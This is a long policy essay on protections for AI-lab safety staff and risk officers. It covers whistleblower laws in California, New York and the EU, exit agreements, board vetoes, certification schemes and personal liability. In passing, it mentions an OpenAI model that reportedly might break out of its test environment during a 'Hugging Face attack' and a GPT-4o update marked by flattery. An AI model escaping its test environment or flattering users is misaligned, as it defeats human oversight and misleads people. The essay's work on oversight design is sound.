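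None of these departures is known to have stopped a launch. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra three days before it dismissed Wang, Korbak and Balesni and several days before Robinson's essay, so the public dispute cannot have caused the cancellation. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place, but the company released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three weeks later, before the Accord's outside auditors were due.

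Later in the month Sharma resigned, Anthropic put into effect version 3.0 of its main safety policy, which dropped the fixed limit on the company's own risks. He might well have disliked the change, but no public evidence connects it to his resignation. A company seldom rewrites its main safety policy in two weeks, so the new version was presumably well advanced when he left.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate of retaliation

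Calculating how often a company punishes objectors requires knowing how many people objected, and no frontier developer publishes that number. Three dismissals at OpenAI in the year to October 2026 would be an alarming share if 10 people had raised serious objections in that time. If 600 had, three dismissals would be half of one percent, and some of those might have been deserved.

The researcher would also need a comparison with people who did not object. Suppose a company has 200 safety staff, and in one year 40 of them object to something and 160 do not. It dismisses two of the 40 and four of the 160:

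| | Staff | Dismissed | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objected | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Did not object | 160 | 4 | 2.5% |

Two of the six objectors here lose their jobs, which is twice the rate for other staff, but the rates would be the same if the company had dismissed one objector fewer. Reporters would write about those two and ignore the four who kept their jobs, so the public record would consist entirely of objectors who lost their jobs, even at a company that treated everyone alike.

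Public cases also leave out some harm. No count includes employees who decide not to object after seeing what happened to a colleague, and a company that frightened everyone into silence would have no retaliation to report. Some disputes end in a payment and a promise of confidentiality, others in a poor performance rating or a dull assignment. Even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general could not establish why some dissenters' ratings had fallen.

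The *Right to Warn* letter includes a few of the objectors who are missing from the public record. Six of its 13 signatories withheld their names, and four of those six still worked at OpenAI. They may have had nothing to fear, but they evidently didn't want to risk being named. Because they are anonymous, outsiders can't trace what happened to them.

Safety staff also leave for ordinary reasons, such as a large salary offer from a rival, a wish to start their own organisation, or tiredness. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI and continued the same kind of research there. His resignation was clearly a protest, but a colleague who made the same move without publicly explaining it might just have preferred the new job.

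### Half of a safety team

The best-known estimate of departures comes from Kokotajlo, who told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained after several months of departures. He thought people had been giving up one by one rather than coordinating their exits.

Losing 14 of 30 people is far from normal turnover. Even if a fifth of the group left in a normal year, that would be only six people. Either something about OpenAI in 2024 drove these researchers away, or something elsewhere strongly attracted them.

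The figure is still an estimate by someone who had resigned in protest, and it depends on who counts as a safety researcher. Fortune used the term for people working on techniques to keep a future AGI system from posing catastrophic risks. That would exclude people who block fraud or test today's chatbots for bias, whom OpenAI could have been hiring at the same time. The count also has no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether safety staff left faster than other employees. OpenAI lost many other senior people in 2024, including its chief technology officer.

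Teams can also shrink without anyone leaving. When OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, all seven employees moved to other work within the company. They may or may not have continued to work on safety.

Kokotajlo's figure counts departures, and very few of the people who left are known to have been dismissed. It is decent evidence that many safety researchers no longer wanted to work at OpenAI, but poor evidence of how the company treated those who complained.

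House Democrats asked OpenAI whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. A company that denies firing anyone for that reason can answer "no" without giving any figures. A more useful question would be how many employees had formally objected to a launch or training run in the past two years, and how many of them still worked there.

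## Which laws and contracts protect staff who object

Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid retaliation against employees who make certain kinds of reports to certain people. Warnings about AI often fall outside these laws because the dangerous conduct they describe is legal.

### Dangerous but legal

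Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken the law, such as an accountant who finds false invoices. They offer little protection to a researcher who thinks a model could help someone make a weapon, because in most places no specific law forbids releasing such a model. The *Right to Warn* letter complained in 2024 that many of the risks its signatories feared "are not yet regulated", according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

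Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, use the Hugging Face attack as an example. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen that OpenAI's model might break out of its test environment and had warned a government body. A federal law protects warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only when they come from government employees.

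### California's SB 53

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or to someone with authority at the company. SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own safety framework or mislead the public about catastrophic risk, so section 1102.5 also protects any employee who reports either violation, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains.

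A precise framework therefore helps staff as well as the attorney general. If a company promises to finish every biological test before a release, a junior tester can report any test the company skips.

SB 53 also lets some employees report a danger when nobody has broken the law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets these conditions:

- The person must be a "covered employee", one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures someone.
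- The person must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. That means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The danger must come from expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, from a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from a model that escapes control.
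- The report must go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

LawAI expects the definition to include most people whose work relates to AI safety, though a court could read it more narrowly. The definition leaves out contractors, who do much of the testing, and doesn't mention former employees. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

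The list of dangers is also narrow. A cyberattack that a criminal directs does not count, however much damage it does. The testers' doubts about GPT-4o in 2025 and Ryan Beiermeister's objection to erotic chat would not have qualified either.

Large developers must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use to report anonymously. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out anyone the report accuses. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to be protected against retaliation. LawAI points out that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punishes them.

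The rules on proof favor the employee, who must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. If this rule had applied to Margaret Mitchell at Google, and her complaints had qualified, Google would have had to show that it dismissed other people who copied documents. A judge can also order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues and award legal fees to an employee who wins.

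The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, so the employee's lawsuit is a bigger threat to the company. A larger weakness is that a report may achieve nothing. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger doesn't involve breaking the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports it reviews, which may give outsiders their first regular count.

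### New York covers more

New York's RAISE Act appears to add no whistleblower protection, but the state's general law already goes further than SB 53. Since 2022, section 740 of the Labor Law has covered current and former employees and many independent contractors. It protects them when they report a violation of the law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the danger falls below SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. LawAI reads section 740 as covering significant harm to even one person. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in the dangerous activity.

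Employees must usually try to tell their employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent and serious danger. The main limit for AI safety is geographic, because OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco and California law governs most of their safety staff's contracts.

### The EU directive and the AI Act

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in the fields it lists. The AI Act extended it to breaches of the act from August 2, 2026. The directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, job applicants and former staff. It also forbids retaliation against a whistleblower's colleagues or relatives in their own jobs.

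Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to tell the person who made it what they have done about it. People can also go straight to a regulator. An employer that dismisses someone who has made a protected report has to prove that it had other grounds. No contract can waive these rights.

The directive still protects only reports of a breach, or of a reasonable suspicion that one has happened or is very likely to happen. But the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a reckless launch may be illegal. An employee in Europe may therefore be able to report a danger that an employee in California could report only if it met SB 53's definition of catastrophe. Some countries go further, such as France, which also protects reports of a threat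 to the general interest.

The directive takes effect through each country's own law and mainly helps people who work in Europe. It may not cover someone on a Californian contract.

### A federal bill that has not passed

Congress has protected whistleblowers one industry at a time, such as when it covered nuclear workers in 1978, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with senators from both parties on May 15, 2025. The Senate referred it to a committee that day, and Legisletter's bill tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, listed no further action as of June 2026.

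That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment does not appear to have become law by early December. If the original bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who warn their managers, a regulator or Congress about a breach of federal law or a substantial and specific danger from AI. A worker who won a case could get their job back, compensation and double their lost pay. Nobody could sign these rights away in an employment contract.

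Whistleblower advocates support the bill but want changes. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object most strongly to wording that protects an employee only if the employer also failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger. A company that had added a weak filter could argue that it had responded and that the employee therefore had no protection. The bill also omits breaches of state laws such as SB 53, even though states are writing most of the rules.

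Other bills could change these protections. The Great American AI Act, a draft two House members released in June 2026, includes whistleblower protections but would override some state AI laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Three newer bills would leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Passing any of them will be hard. In September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

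### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a contract that required departing OpenAI employees never to criticise the company or reveal that they had promised not to. Vox reported in May that year that anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for Kokotajlo was worth nearly $2 million.

Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within a week of the first report, the company told former staff that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise.

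A threat like this can work even if the company never carries it out. An employee with most of their family's savings in company shares has to decide whether to speak up before knowing whether the company is bluffing or what a court would do. Sayidali and colleagues cite a federal finding that broad confidentiality agreements discourage employees from reporting even when the agreements are unenforceable, because employees don't know that a court would reject them.

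Even with the clause removed, an employer can still hurt a critic by excluding them from share sales, because employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. A stock-market listing reduces this problem, since staff can eventually sell to anyone.

SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees from making the reports it protects. A promise never to criticise the company in public could still be legal if it made an exception for those reports. Financial regulators have a stronger rule, which bans companies from imposing agreements that impede reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, whether or not the agreements silence anyone. One company paid $18 million under that rule in fiscal year 2024. Sayidali and colleagues want the same rule for AI. They also want the federal bill to name the loss of equity as retaliation.

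Anthropic had a milder version of the problem. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some severance agreements had contained promises not to criticise the company. He said Anthropic would not enforce those promises against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

### What the companies promise now

OpenAI published its full policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and for at least a year it was the only frontier developer known to have done so. The other companies' public promises are shorter or more general. The details below date mostly from 2024 and 2025, except for Anthropic's reporting procedure.

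| Company | What it has published | What it offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A full policy on raising concerns | An anonymous hotline, a ban on retaliation, and recognition of the right to go to government agencies |
| Anthropic | A reporting procedure in its Responsible Scaling Policy | Anonymous reports of breaches of that policy, with quarterly updates to the board |
| Google | A general code of conduct | A ban on retaliation for reporting breaches of the code, company policy or the law |
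| Microsoft | A general code of conduct | Anonymous reporting and a ban on retaliation |
| Meta | A general code of conduct | Internal reporting and a ban on retaliation |
| xAI | A short passage in its 2025 safety framework | Protection for telling government agencies about imminent threats to public safety |

Most of these promises concern misconduct, so it is less clear whether they protect an employee who thinks colleagues applied the rules correctly but reached a dangerous conclusion. xAI's promise does cover dangers that break no law, but only if the danger is imminent and the employee reports it to the government.

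When a company publishes its whistleblower policy, prospective employees and outside lawyers can check the terms, and journalists can compare them with what the company did. The EU's Code of Practice lists a published whistleblower policy as one sign of a healthy risk culture. But American courts do not always treat a company policy as a binding contract, so an employee who relies on one still needs a law that protects them.

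### One employee and four disclosures

Suppose an employee named Nora Feld tests an AI model for biological risks. A week before launch, she has good evidence that it can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and her managers have cancelled the tests that would settle the question. The table shows whether the law protects her from retaliation if she works in San Francisco, and if she does the same job in Munich on a German contract.

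| Whom she tells | San Francisco | Munich |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her manager | Yes | Probably, if she suspects a breach of the AI Act; the official channel is safer |
| The board | Probably | Probably, with the same condition |
| A regulator | Yes for the attorney general or a federal authority; doubtful for the EU's AI Office | Yes, if she suspects a breach |
| An outside research group | No | Probably not |

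In California, the simplest case is Feld telling her manager, because she is a covered employee, the danger is one the law lists and her manager has authority over her. She should describe the danger as well as the defect. "This test is too easy" might not qualify for protection, but "I think this model could help someone start an epidemic" would. A colleague in marketing who said the same thing would need to point to a broken law to be protected.

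Protection for a direct report to the board is less certain. SB 53 doesn't mention directors among the people who may receive one, though a board presumably has authority over everyone at the company. This is more complicated at OpenAI, where the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board but staff work for the company. She could use the anonymous channel, whose reports must reach directors, but the law allows a quarter to pass them on and the launch is in a week.

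Feld has the strongest protection when she writes to a regulator, but the practical result also varies most. California's attorney general can receive her warning but may find no violation to act on. The EU's AI Office has more power to act and has run an online channel for whistleblowers since November 2025. She can use it with legal protection from Munich, but she might not be protected if she uses it from San Francisco, because the AI Office is neither the attorney general nor a federal authority.

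Finally, Feld could send her results to a research group that specialises in biological risk and ask whether she is right. A scientist would naturally do this, but neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects it. The EU directive protects disclosure to the public in some circumstances, such as when a regulator has failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. A private message to a research group is not a report to an authority, and it is unclear whether it counts as a public disclosure. In Munich, Feld might therefore be better protected if she published her warning than if she first asked an expert to check it.

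### The case for secrecy

The company has good reasons to object to that message. Feld's results might contain instructions for making the pathogen, or show which questions get past the model's safeguards. Other documents could help a rival copy the model or a foreign government steal it. Leopold Aschenbrenner was worried about that kind of theft when he wrote to OpenAI's board. Once an outsider has a file, the company cannot control who else sees it, and many outside safety researchers have friends at competing developers.

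Protecting disclosures to any self-described research group would make it hard for a company to discipline a leaker who claimed to be worried about safety. Legislators have tried to avoid this by directing reports to officials who can keep them confidential. California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law and tells officials to consider trade secrets before passing the reports on. A 2016 federal law also lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law.

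Reporting concerns to officials works if the officials understand what they receive. At present, much of the expertise is in private groups such as METR, which the companies have invited in. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) notes that on September 12, 2026, Altman called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni and two colleagues for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

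A company could sincerely want evaluators to see what it has chosen to show them and still treat an unplanned conversation with them as a leak. But an evaluator often learns most from an employee who mentions a test that is not in the official file.

Evaluators also risk retaliation, and SB 53 does not protect them from it. Gitau and colleagues find that the federal bill would not cover evaluators who work for a separate organisation. A developer that dislikes their findings can end their access. California passed a law in September 2026 to certify independent AI evaluators. Legislators could later add certified groups to the list of people who may receive a protected report, provided that the groups kept it confidential, which would help someone in Feld's position without protecting every leak.

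### Is the risk officer covered?

Raising objections is part of a risk officer's job, and some American courts have denied legal protection to employees who raised concerns as part of their jobs. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled that the constitutional right to free speech does not cover what public employees say as part of their official duties. In 1996, a federal appeals court rejected a retaliation claim from a personnel director who had warned her employer about unpaid overtime, because checking for such problems was her job. To be protected, she would have had to step outside that role and act against the company.

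The main whistleblower laws for AI protect even employees whose job includes reporting risks. SB 53 protects people because they are responsible for managing the risk, so a court that excluded them for doing their jobs would leave almost nobody protected. Section 1102.5 applies whether or not reporting is part of the employee's duties, and New York's law has similar wording. The EU directive expressly covers members of a company's management. A salaried risk officer therefore has protection on paper in California, New York and the EU, but an outside consultant in the same role would have little in California.

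Retaliation is harder to prove when the person dismissed is a risk officer. If a company dismisses an ordinary researcher a week after the only time they raised a concern, the timing is suspicious. A risk officer may object to something every month, so a dismissal will come soon after an objection whatever the reason for it. The chief executive can also say, sometimes truthfully, that the officer had poor judgement and objected to everything.

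Gitau and colleagues propose that the law presume retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the company can show otherwise. That would suit an employee who speaks up once, but an officer who made a protected report every two months would always be within the 90 days, and the company would have to justify even a deserved dismissal. A court might accept that burden on the company as necessary for the officer's independence, or it might start to treat the officer's routine advice as too ordinary to count as a report.

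## Powers and protections that would make the officer hard to overrule

Whistleblower laws mostly help a risk officer after the company has punished them. Other rules could make it harder to punish the officer or set aside their objection, and most of these rules already exist in another industry.

Frontier developers have adopted few of these powers and protections. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of 12 developers with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft and two smaller developers scored 25%. Most of the frameworks did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto.

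### Who can dismiss the officer

The simplest protection is for the board alone to appoint the officer, set the officer's pay and decide on any dismissal. The EU's 2013 banking directive forbids banks from removing their head of risk without their supervisory directors' approval. The studies of bank reporting lines give some indirect support for this protection, though the evidence comes from very few banks.

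A chief executive who can't dismiss an officer can still cut the officer's staff or exclude the officer from meetings. The chief executive may also sit on the board and be the directors' main source of information about the officer. A company can address part of this by having its independent directors set the risk team's budget and decide whether to dismiss the officer. No rule can make colleagues include the officer in informal conversations, where they may settle a good deal.

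The EU's data protection officers have a different kind of protection. Organisations that handle a lot of personal data must appoint one to check that they comply with privacy law. The officer takes no instructions on how to do the job and reports to the highest level of management, and the company may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. Because a company can always give another reason for a dismissal, Germany requires "just cause", meaning grounds serious enough for immediate dismissal, to dismiss an officer whom a company was obliged to appoint. This protection lasts for a year after the officer leaves the role.

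The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered the German rule in *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022). A company had made its head of legal affairs its data protection officer in February 2018. In July it gave her notice, saying that it was reorganising and would outsource both jobs. German courts held that a reorganisation did not count as just cause, and the CJEU ruled that EU law allowed Germany to be this strict. Under the basic EU rule, she would presumably have had to show that the company dismissed her for doing her job. Paul Moore also lost his job at HBOS in what the bank called a reorganisation, so the German rule blocks a kind of dismissal that companies use.

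The court also ruled that protection must not prevent the removal of an officer who is no longer qualified or who fails to do the work. In the CJEU's *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), a data protection officer also chaired the works council, which represents employees. His company removed him as data protection officer at the request of a state privacy official, and argued that the two roles conflicted. The court left German judges to decide whether they did, but ruled that national law must not protect an officer with a conflict of interests from removal. According to the National Law Review's *CJEU Clarifies Rules on Conflict of Interest in Relation to DPO Role* (2023), the officer can't also decide why and how the organisation processes personal data.

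An AI version of that test would exclude anyone who decides which models to build and how to train them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, would probably have to give up either his research duties or the protected post. This exclusion seems right, because an officer who judges their own work is a bigger problem if nobody can remove them.

Protection from dismissal could leave a company stuck with a poor officer. Some German lawyers complained similarly about the economic pressure to keep a data protection officer once appointed. A board could limit the problem by appointing its risk officer for a fixed term, perhaps four years, and allowing earlier dismissal only for written reasons, such as incompetence.

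A company could also be required to notify a regulator when the officer leaves, as British banks are for their senior managers. The company would probably cite only "personal reasons", judging by the references that British banks must exchange when they hire senior staff. Hickman and Brener (2024), in *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, found that fear of lawsuits made some of these references vague. The officer should therefore send the regulator a separate, confidential account that no severance agreement can forbid. An official would still learn from a vague company notice that the post was empty, and could then ask about the next launch.

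### Pay that does not depend on the launch

A company can easily avoid paying its risk officer a bonus for each launch. The incentive created by shares is harder to remove, because shares make up much of the pay at frontier developers and a successful launch can raise their value.

British banks must defer part of the bonuses of senior staff whose decisions create large risks, and pay a substantial part in shares or similar instruments. If something goes wrong, the bank can withhold the deferred part or reclaim money it has already paid. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, counted nearly 400 events between 2014 and 2018 that led firms to cut someone's bonus, in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). Banks evidently used the power, but the figures don't show whether people took fewer risks because of it.

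Deferred pay gives the company something to take away from a risk officer. An officer has a strong reason to go along with a chief executive who can cancel $5 million of the officer's shares. It would be safer to pay a good salary and shares that arrive on fixed dates, and to let only the independent directors withhold the shares, and only for proven misconduct. The officer should also have the same right as everyone else to join company share sales.

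This doesn't remove the officer's interest in a high share price. Paying the officer only in cash would, but a scientist who could earn far more in research might then refuse the job. A rich company could solve that by offering a high cash salary. A start-up may have to pay partly in shares and rely more on other protections.

### A second signature and a veto

Under a two-signature rule, the company can't release a model until both the chief executive and the risk officer have signed. Anthropic comes close with its joint decisions, but its policy does not specify what happens if Kaplan refuses. Anthropic could settle that by adding a sentence saying that the release waits until both have signed or the board has decided.

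That sentence gives the officer a veto that only the board can lift. The chief executive can still argue for launching, but has to persuade the directors. OpenAI already has a board committee that could hear such a case, but its published rules don't provide for an officer whose refusal would automatically send the case there.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a stronger version for a hypothetical project run by the US government. Staff would have to convince a board of technical experts that the work was safe at four points: before training a model, after its initial training, before using it themselves, and before giving it access to new systems. Each time, they could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

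The strength of a veto depends partly on how many votes it takes to lift it. In a committee of five, three directors could lift a veto by simple majority. If lifting it took four votes, any two directors could keep it in place. On OpenAI's committee, Paul Christiano would then need only one ally, instead of two, to uphold the officer's veto of a launch.

Part-time directors may believe the chief executive, who knows the business better and can present the case more often. The veto would then be only a short delay. But without the veto, they might not have heard about the dispute at all, and voting on it makes it harder for them to claim later that they didn't know.

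An officer whose only power is a veto may hesitate to use it over a moderate doubt. The company should also let the officer attach conditions to a launch, such as a lower spending limit for an AI agent, or delay the launch for a few days without calling a board meeting.

### The person who certifies each batch of medicine

Drug makers in the EU have gone further than any AI company in making a release depend on one person. Under *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), a company can't get a manufacturing authorisation without at least one "qualified person". Article 51 makes that person responsible, whatever their relationship with the manufacturer, for checking that each batch complies with the law and the terms on which regulators approved the medicine. The qualified person records each certificate in a register, which must stay open to inspectors for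 at least five years.

Under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), a batch must stay at the factory or travel under quarantine to another approved site until the qualified person has certified it. The company needs safeguards, such as separate storage, to keep uncertified medicine out of the stock it sells. The qualified person can delegate 21 kinds of check but must personally ensure three things, including that the certificate is in the register.

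If something unexpected happens during production, the qualified person may still certify the batch. Even when a customer is waiting for the delivery, the product must meet its registered specifications, and an assessment must conclude that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible.

An AI company could copy much of this. Its risk officer would certify that the exact version customers will get has passed every required test, that staff have finished investigating odd results, and that the safeguards are switched on. The computers that serve the model would not run a version without a certificate. If engineers made last-minute improvements, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-6.2 Astra, the improved version would need its own certificate.

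The comparison has a serious weakness because no regulator approves frontier models in advance. A qualified person compares a batch with a standard that a regulator has already approved, and doesn't have to decide whether the medicine is worth selling. An AI officer would often have to judge both the standard and whether the model is worth releasing. Two honest officers might reach different conclusions from the same tests. An officer certifying the 2025 update to GPT-4o would also have missed its flattery, because none of the required tests measured it.

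A narrower certificate would still help with simpler failures. If researchers hadn't finished a biological test, the officer could refuse to certify that they had, without proving that the model was dangerous. The qualified person also has some support from outside the company. Under the European Union's directive, countries enforce the person's duties through official measures or a professional code, and may suspend someone accused of neglecting them. The risk of losing the right to practise gives the person a good reason to refuse an impatient boss, but AI has no such profession yet.

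There is little evidence on how many bad batches the rule has stopped. Every EU manufacturer must have a qualified person, so researchers have no obvious group of similar companies without one to compare them with.

### The right to stop work

At Toyota, anyone on a production line who suspects a fault can pull a cord to stop the line. Many construction and manufacturing companies have "stop work authority" programmes, which let employees refuse to continue in hazardous conditions. Hastings-Woodhouse would give technical staff a similar right over the training of AI models.

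In her proposal, a junior researcher who saw signs of extreme danger could order an immediate halt to a training run, and a designated senior colleague would carry it out. Staff would take turns in that role, and whoever held it would stay away from the model so that it couldn't persuade them to ignore the order. The researcher would then have about an hour to justify the pause to the risk and compliance teams. If they found the concern credible, it would go to the board within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people.

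American law gives workers a narrower right. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), two maintenance workers refused to step onto a wire screen high above a factory floor, less than two weeks after a colleague fell through it and died. The Supreme Court upheld a rule against punishing workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. As Hastings-Woodhouse points out, this lets workers refuse their own work but doesn't let them halt a whole project.

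She acknowledges that someone could use the right for sabotage. A company could instead let staff request a pause and promise a quick answer, but that would be slower in an emergency. The time limit caps most of the cost. If a training run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, an hour-long false alarm wastes $200,000. Twenty a year would cost $4 million, which a frontier developer could afford, though restarting a run may take longer than stopping it.

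The right to stop work suits training and testing better than launches, because there is usually time to reach the risk officer before a launch. It might have helped the two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. If they could have stopped a test, an executive would have had to take responsibility for restarting it.

### Sending every override to the board and a regulator

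A company could be required to send its override record to every independent director and to a regulator whenever it launches a model without the risk officer's agreement. A chief executive who knows that outsiders will read the reasons for an override may think harder about them, though the officer would gain no new power over the release.

Britain's experience with another reporting duty is discouraging. Banks must tell their regulators when they formally discipline someone for breaking conduct rules, for example with a written warning, a suspension or a pay cut. In the roughly four and a half years to October 2020, the Prudential Regulation Authority received 16 such reports about senior managers, who held about 7,850 posts, and called the number modest. The low number may reflect good conduct, but banks could also avoid a report by speaking to someone informally instead of issuing a formal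 warning. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (April 2026) announced plans to remove the detailed reporting duty from legislation and leave the matter to regulators' rules.

An AI reporting rule should therefore depend on an event that a company can't easily rename, such as the launch of a model without the officer's signature. The officer should send the report, because the company has less reason to. Where possible, the report should go out before the launch, when the regulator could still prevent an accident.

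Officials may lack the staff or legal power to do much with these reports, but they would still know which launches to examine first. Worse, companies might avoid reports by hiring officers who never object, which is another reason for the board to choose the officer.

### Does personal liability help?

The UK introduced its Senior Managers Regime for banks in March 2016, after a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The commission wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The most senior people in a bank, including its chief risk officer, now need regulators' approval. Each has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to control the area it covers. Regulators can fine those who don't.

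A failure at TSB, a British bank, closely resembles a bad launch decision. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed immediately. A large share of its 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts, and the bank did not return to normal until December. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, had assured the board that the main supplier was ready, without making sure that TSB had enough evidence for this. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he agreed to settle. TSB had already received a fine of £48.65 million.

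Abarca got into trouble for giving approval too easily. The prospect of similar trouble is the right incentive for a risk officer who has to certify a model based on other people's tests.

It is harder to establish whether the regime has made managers firmer in general. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had changed behaviour for the better, but the regulator warned against reading too much into what banks tell their own supervisor. An independent survey found that the share of bank staff who thought their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The regime may not have caused all of this modest improvement. Mondaq reports that a trade association's survey of 60 senior managers found that banks had become more cautious about taking risks.

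Hickman and Brener (2025), in *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context*, interviewed people who had worked under the regime. The interviewees agreed that accountability and record-keeping had improved but disagreed about the effect on culture. Some described a "cover your back" mentality in which managers called their lawyers and avoided risk. A defensive risk officer might refuse every launch or, worse, approve every launch and keep detailed records to prove that they followed the procedure. None of this research measured whether risk officers stopped more bad decisions.

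The UK's accountability rules appear to have deterred fewer candidates than feared. When the rules took effect, Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* reported that some bankers were avoiding senior posts and even playing down their importance. Eight years later, Hickman and Brener found a general view that the regime had done little to hinder recruitment, and no support for claims that candidates demanded "danger money". Some candidates hesitated, particularly over part-time board seats. AI companies might find recruitment harder, because far fewer people are qualified and most of them can get a well-paid research job with no personal liability.

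Few senior managers have paid a fine. In April 2022 regulators had 47 open investigations into people in senior posts, according to an analysis by the law firm Macfarlanes, *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*. Hickman and Brener's interviewees disagreed on whether the small number of penalties was a failure or a sign that the regime prevented trouble. The government's 2026 reforms aim to halve the burden on firms and let banks fill some senior posts without prior approval, but they keep individual accountability.

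For AI companies, the main danger is holding the wrong person liable. A chief executive who launches a model over the officer's recorded objection should be held responsible for it. An officer who takes the blame but has no power to stop the launch is a scapegoat, and a sensible candidate would turn the job down.

### A simple model of overriding and objecting

In a hypothetical example, a company would earn an extra $200 million by launching a model on time, but its risk officer objects. Most of any harm from the launch would fall on other people, and the company's own share of the expected harm is $50 million. If the override became public, the company would also lose $500 million in fines, lawsuits and customers. Management overrides the officer when the gain is larger than the company's share of the expected harm plus the expected penalty, which is the $500 million loss multiplied by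 the probability that the override becomes public.

| | 5% chance of exposure | 90% chance of exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected penalty | $25 million | $450 million |
| Company's share of expected harm | $50 million | $50 million |
| Total expected cost | $75 million | $500 million |
| Gain from launching on time | $200 million | $200 million |
| Decision | Override | Wait |

The decision changes at a 30% chance of exposure, where the expected cost is also $200 million. Requiring a company to report overrides could raise the chance of exposure above 30% without any increase in the penalty.

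Exposure achieves little if the penalty is small. With a penalty of $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation in California, the total cost would be only $51 million even if exposure were certain, and management would still launch. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be enough to deter a large developer, but only if the override was part of a breach of the AI Act.

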